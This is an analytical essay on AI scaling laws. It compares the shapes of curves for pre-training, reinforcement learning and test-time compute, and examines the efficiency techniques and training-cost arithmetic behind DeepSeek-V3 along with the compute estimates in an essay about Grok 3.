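Li Wei accepted S-curves as a way to describe scaling and agreed that one could follow another. But in a February reply, Li objected to the number of curves, arguing that reinforcement learning and test-time compute probably share one. R1 learned to write long chains of thought in training, so its test-time compute is a by-product of reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, by contrast, searches through possible moves while it plays. Li didn't think there could be a test-time scaling law unless users could control the amount of reasoning, which R1 didn't allow. Dr. Lu also saw some overlap between reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

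Li also expected reasoning models to run into practical limits quickly, because users will only wait so long for a reply. Months of pre-training don't make a model's replies slower, but training it to reason at length slows every reply.

The objection about control applied more to R1's chat product than to the technology. DeepSeek had already raised R1-Zero's AIME score by taking the most common of many answers, which uses more computation without further training. OpenAI's o3-mini, released two weeks before Li's reply, let developers choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

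Li Wei had become more hopeful by March, when, by his account, Zhang agreed that users lacked this control. His view changed because he had used OpenAI's "deep research" button, which extended o3-mini's reasoning from a minute or two to as much as ten minutes. Li called this a precursor of test-time scaling and imagined models working for hours or days. However, deep research also searches the web, so better answers may come as much from new material as from longer reasoning.

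Control over how much a model reasons has since become common. Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* (2025) has one mode for thinking and another for direct answers, and other developers offer several levels of effort. In January 2026, Raschka wrote in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* that every major provider relied on some form of test-time scaling.

Researchers can also measure the curve that Li thought was missing. Dong, Xu and colleagues varied the number of chains of thought, the number of final answers drawn from each chain, and the point at which they cut the chain off. On five reasoning benchmarks, the gains were log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. Their measure, Pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct, so users would benefit fully only if they could identify the correct one. The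 score also can't exceed 100 per cent, so this curve must eventually flatten too.

In February 2025, Li cited proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a task that might justify a week of computation. Li doubted both that language models could do such things at all and that extreme cases could serve as data points for a sustainable scaling law. The AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 removes the first doubt. The second remains because a curve needs results on comparable problems at several levels of computation, and the proof is a single result.

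### How reinforcement learning scales

The S-curve has better support for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Wolfe warns that scaling laws for reinforcement learning are "much messier and bespoke", partly because researchers measure different things. According to a study that Wolfe quotes, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the computation used for pre-training. The study estimates that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

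The researchers behind that study fitted saturating curves to their results. They found that some changes to the training method raise the ceiling, while others mainly help a model approach it sooner. Their curves use the logarithm of computation, which turns the logistic formula into

$$P(C) = \frac{P_{max}}{1 + (C_0/C)^K}.$$

Far above the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling is roughly P_max(C₀/C)^K, which is a power law. The late part of this S-curve therefore looks almost the same as a power law approaching a limit. Much of the apparent conflict between the two shapes comes from putting plain computation into the formula, as Architect does.

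In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark data to compare the gains from more training with those from longer answers. Ord finds that a gain that takes 100 times as much test-time compute typically takes 10,000 times as much compute in reinforcement learning. Ord also argues that the recent increases in this kind of training were affordable only because it started so small. R1-Zero's figure supports this, since about 27 times as much reinforcement learning would match its pre-training, and 10,000 times as much would be 375 times its pre-training. On this view, most future gains from reasoning models will have to come from longer answers.

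Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning is limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Falling costs make long answers more affordable but don't change Ord's exchange rate. The limited data is a more serious problem, since a rate based on a few models from one company could easily change with a better training method.

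Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a fairly clean example of gains from further training. According to Wallstreetcn, it has the same base model and 753 billion parameters as GLM-5.2, but had an extra month of reinforcement learning and practice on long tasks. It scored 60 on a composite index, up from 53 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had evidently not reached its limit, though two scores aren't enough to tell whether its gains had begun to slow.

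Ord's comparison partly supports Li. If reinforcement learning helps mainly by making long answers useful, training and answer length don't contribute independently. But a developer can train a model further while holding its answers at the same length, or let it think for longer without more training. Performance depends on both, so each has its own curve when the other is fixed. R1's training increased both at once, which is why Li saw one curve. Zhang's three laws reasonably describe three things a developer can vary, but adding their gains together would be a mistake.

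### Finding the ceiling in advance

Even if the S-curve is the right shape, it may be of little use for forecasting, because early data can show that growth is fast but can't distinguish a low ceiling nearby from a high one further off. For example, suppose one logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of 10 and a steepness of 1, and another has the same steepness but a ceiling of 200 and a midpoint of 10.7. At C = 7 their values are 4.7 and 4.8, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. At C = 12 they are 88 and 157.

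Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects failed forecasts that growth would slow. Forecasters have repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, and it has kept growing. In early 2026 a team from Wharton, the business school, fitted curves to data from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and predicted a slowdown. The next model released didn't fit the prediction.

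A forecaster who understands the process behind a curve can predict it better. In an epidemic, the number of people who can catch the disease limits the number of cases. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each with physical limits that an engineer could have worked out. This is close to Zhang's picture of one curve following another. Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. By that rule, AI scaling, counted from 2019, would last roughly seven more years, with a 22 per cent chance of lasting less than two. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date, and reinforcement learning for reasoning models has a much shorter history than AI scaling as a whole.

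Test scores may also level off because the test is too easy, rather than because reinforcement learning has reached its limit. VibeThinker-3B scored 97.1 on the AIME, so even a model much better at mathematics could barely raise the score. To find the limit of reinforcement learning, researchers need problems that the best models still fail, and they have to keep replacing those problems as models improve.

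## What V3's efficiency meant for compute

How far a developer gets along any of these curves depends partly on the price of computation, and V3 needed much less computation than most people expected of a strong base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the savings, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team fitted the design to its chips. These were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections to comply with regulations.

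### Where the savings came from

Most of V3's saving in arithmetic comes from its mixture-of-experts design. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that handles every token. For each token, the layer scores all 256 and uses the eight with the highest scores. Zhao and colleagues report that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for a Llama model with 405 billion. V3 therefore needs about a tenth as many operations as the Llama model but only just over a third fewer than the Qwen model, so the saving is an order of magnitude, as they describe it, only in the comparison with Llama.

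The design works badly if a few experts attract most of the tokens, because their chips fall behind while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but this can make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction, a number added to each expert's score when choosing the eight. It lowers that number after any step in which the expert was overloaded and raises it if the expert was underused. The original score still determines how much the expert's output counts.

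A server must store all of V3's parameters, even though the model uses only a small share of them for each token. At one byte each, the 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, and R1 is the same size. NewBeeNLP's digest of the Grok 3 essay mentions the trouble this caused for people who wanted to run R1 themselves.

V3 saves memory elsewhere. While a model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store grows with the length of the text. V3 compresses it with a method called multi-head latent attention:

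$$c_t = W^{D}h_t, \qquad k_t = W^{K}c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{V}c_t.$$

Here h is the model's internal representation of token t, and the W matrices are learned. V3 stores only the short vector c and a small key for the token's position, from which it can recover the full keys k and values v. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for the Qwen model and 516 for the Llama model. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens late in its training. An answer of that length would take 4.6 gigabytes with V3's design and 33.8 with Llama's, so DeepSeek already had a base model well suited to long chains of thought.

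DeepSeek also ran most of V3's matrix multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles their speed, but 8 bits cover a narrow range of values. A program has to scale each group of numbers to fit the range, and one unusually large number pushes the rest of its group towards zero. DeepSeek kept the groups small (128 numbers at a time for the values passing through the model), so each large number affects fewer others.

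Another problem was that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to more precise storage after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit version's.

The last of the main savings, multi-token prediction, helps most when the model is generating text. V3 learns to predict the next two tokens instead of only one. A small extra module can then draft the second token, which the main model checks. The draft is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so each step should produce 1.8 to 1.9 tokens on average. In DeepSeek's tests, the module made generation 1.8 times as fast.

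### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek priced V3's training at $2 per chip-hour, which it assumed as the rent for an H800.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Further training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

It is possible to check whether these hours are plausible. A common rule puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters in use count:

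$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another. Including it raises the figure to 250 billion operations per token and the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2,664,000 chip-hours, that is 386 trillion operations per second per chip. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion when training V3 on 2,048 chips. All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so this isn't independent confirmation. But the reported compute for the run looks plausible, because the numbers are consistent and the speed is about 39 per cent of what the chip can do in 16-bit arithmetic.

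The figure excludes earlier research and all the trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* acknowledges. In the larger of its two 8-bit trials, for example, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V3's predecessor, V2, on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. At V2's 155 billion operations per token, that comparison took about 8 per cent as much computation as V3's pre-training.

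The figure also excludes salaries and the upfront cost of a cluster. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network like DeepSeek's costs $4,390 per connection, or about $9 million for 2,048 chips, so the network alone would cost more than the model's headline price. V3's further training also used reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours listed for that stage can hardly include training that model.

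According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, R1's training and data cost only another $294,000, which brings the listed total to $5.87 million. Some of the press compared this kind of figure with the wrong thing. A report from the business outlet Yicai, republished by Wenxuecity (2025), contrasted V3's budget of $6 million with xAI's data centre of 200,000 chips, but V3's budget is the rent for a single training run, while xAI will use its data centre for many.

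Zhang's opinion of V3's cost is unknown. The closest statement in Li Wei's reply is Professor Bai's remark that diminishing returns are inevitable, which is about growth, not the price of a particular model.

### The Grok 3 essay and its arithmetic

The unsigned Grok 3 essay, which can't be attributed to Zhang Junlin, goes into more detail about how to spend a computing budget. Zhang Jian, a co-founder of the Chinese company DataGrand, shared part of its view. He told Yicai that Grok 3's approach was relatively poor value and amounted to exploring the upper limit of performance.

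Zhang ranks test-time compute above reinforcement learning and pre-training. Zhang also claims that more chips mostly let a team test ideas sooner, and don't directly raise the best quality it can reach. With perfect scaling, 100,000 chips could repeat V3's 54 days of pre-training in about 27 hours, so a team with a cluster like xAI's could try many more ideas in a year.

To estimate Grok 3's size, the essay uses the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 model from DeepMind. The rule says how to divide computation C between parameters N and training tokens D. Each should grow with the square root of C:

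$$N \propto C^{1/2}, \qquad D \propto C^{1/2}.$$

The essay assumes that Grok 3 took ten times the computation of Grok 2. The square root of ten is 3.16, so xAI should have roughly tripled both the data and the parameters. If it couldn't find that much data, the essay's estimate is four to five times the parameters. This is roughly right, because the two factors must multiply to ten, which means 2 to 2.5 times the data. Architect's version allows for less than twice the data, which would need more than five times the parameters.

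The essay concludes that Grok 3 has 200 to 500 billion parameters. The rule alone can't produce that estimate, because it only gives Grok 3's expected size relative to Grok 2. The range implies that Grok 2 had roughly 70 to 100 billion parameters, but neither digest explains that starting point.

The estimate also clashes with GeekPark's claim that Grok 3 used 263 times V3's computation, or about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the Chinchilla rule, often rounded to 20 training tokens per parameter, that much computation would mean a model with 2.7 trillion parameters trained on 54 trillion tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters would need 288 trillion tokens to use the same computation, nearly 20 times as many as V3 was trained on. At least one of the two figures is probably far off. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that xAI has not disclosed how much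 computation Grok 3 used.

Later reports about Grok 4 haven't settled the matter. SuanNi, in *Inside Grok-5 and MiniMax-M3*, puts the model at half a trillion parameters, while R&D World repeats a rumour of 3 trillion. The gap may partly reflect different ways of counting parameters. V3 had 22 training tokens for each of its parameters but 400 for each active parameter, so the Chinchilla rule gives very different results depending on whether it is applied to total or active parameters.

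### Does the ranking hold up?

Ord's comparison supports the essay's order for the top two places, since the same gain took far more extra computation in reinforcement learning than at test time. But developers pay for training once and for test-time compute with every answer. Suppose a million dollars of extra training brings the same improvement as an extra cent of reasoning per answer. Longer reasoning is then cheaper up to 100 million answers, after which training is cheaper. A ranking by return therefore means little without the number of answers, which is very large for a popular chatbot.

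Reasoning also costs more when users want it faster, which bears on Li Wei's worry about impatient users. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · 每美元性能* ("performance per dollar") estimates the cost of running DeepSeek's newer model on Nvidia's B200 chips. A million tokens cost $0.20 if each user gets 50 tokens a second, $2.34 at 94 and $5.69 at 138. At those prices, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 200 seconds and cost a fifth of a cent at the slowest speed, or take 72 seconds and cost nearly six cents at the fastest. The benchmark used short exchanges, so long chains of thought would cost more.

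Small models also gain much less from test-time compute than earlier work estimated, according to *Kinetics*, a study of models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The earlier work counted arithmetic but ignored the time a chip spends reading from memory. A server can read a model's parameters once for many users, but it has to read each user's stored keys and values separately, and these grow as the answer gets longer. In a small model, they can soon take up more memory than the parameters. *Kinetics* concludes that test-time compute works better on models above a certain size. V3 compresses its keys and values, which reduces the memory reads, so that threshold may be different for models built like it.

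This partly supports the essay's suggestion that a larger base model helps in the later stages. Grok 3's own results give that suggestion less support. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the reasoning version scored 85 per cent and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 84. VibeThinker-3B's results in competition mathematics also weaken the case for a large base. A large base may still have been necessary to discover the reasoning that smaller models then learned from, but the finished model can evidently be small and still do well on tests with checkable answers.

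The essay's claim that pre-training still brings returns, though poor ones, has held up fairly well. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* points to GPT-4.5, which used nearly ten times the computation of GPT-4 but underwhelmed many users. This doesn't necessarily mean the scaling law failed, since the law predicts only a modest gain from ten times the computation.

The investor's blog post *gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact* uses Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, to argue the opposite. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited better pre-training and post-training for a jump over Gemini 2.5 as large as any the company had seen. But the post also puts both models at a trillion parameters. If that is right, much of the gain may have come from better data or methods, and the title is too strong. The release does show that pre-training could still be improved, and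 a team could find such improvements by running more experiments.

### Did DeepSeek make large budgets unnecessary?

Many people drew a simpler lesson from V3. Li Guojie thought it had also disproved the belief that whoever makes the most advanced chips will dominate AI. This view has some merit, because a company with 2,048 restricted chips had produced a base model that competed with those of much richer rivals. A company clearly didn't need a giant cluster to compete in 2024.

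The Algorithmic Bridge bases its reply on the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat clever hand-made solutions in the long run. The newsletter points out that this lesson is compatible with improving algorithms. It implies only that developers should prefer methods that scale when they have a choice, and DeepSeek had no choice about its chips.

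DeepSeek's own account supports the last point. The network it built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but it ended up with just over two thousand, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". They also treat larger models, more data and more computation as reliable sources of improvement. In the V3 report, DeepSeek says its savings in communication between chips allow it to make models bigger without extra overhead.

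DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 2.4 times as many as V3. Its Chinese rival Moonshot AI went further in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis. Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computation as the previous version, K2. Total parameters are an imperfect guide to how much computation a model needs, since K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Still, neither company treated efficiency as a reason to stop building larger models.

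The Americans didn't either. In the weeks around Grok 3's release, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon raised their planned capital spending for 2025 to a total of hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI announced a data centre about five times as powerful as its existing one. xAI had installed its first 200,000 chips in only 214 days.

The rival reading is stronger on the kind of computing people need. The Chinese trade report *算力集群Scaling Law(尺度规律)还奏效么?* cites a forecast that running models will grow from 65 per cent of the workload on China's AI servers in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2028. Training a very large model uses thousands of chips in one place, but the work of answering questions can be split among smaller clusters. Among companies that run models, the report found no real need for a single cluster of ten thousand chips.

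Even so, fast answers require expensive equipment. Each token V3 writes has to travel between chips that hold different experts, and Zhao and colleagues calculate that an ordinary high-speed network limits V3 to 67 tokens a second. With the faster links in Nvidia's GB200 system, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. At those speeds, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would take two and a half minutes on the ordinary network and about eight seconds on the GB200.
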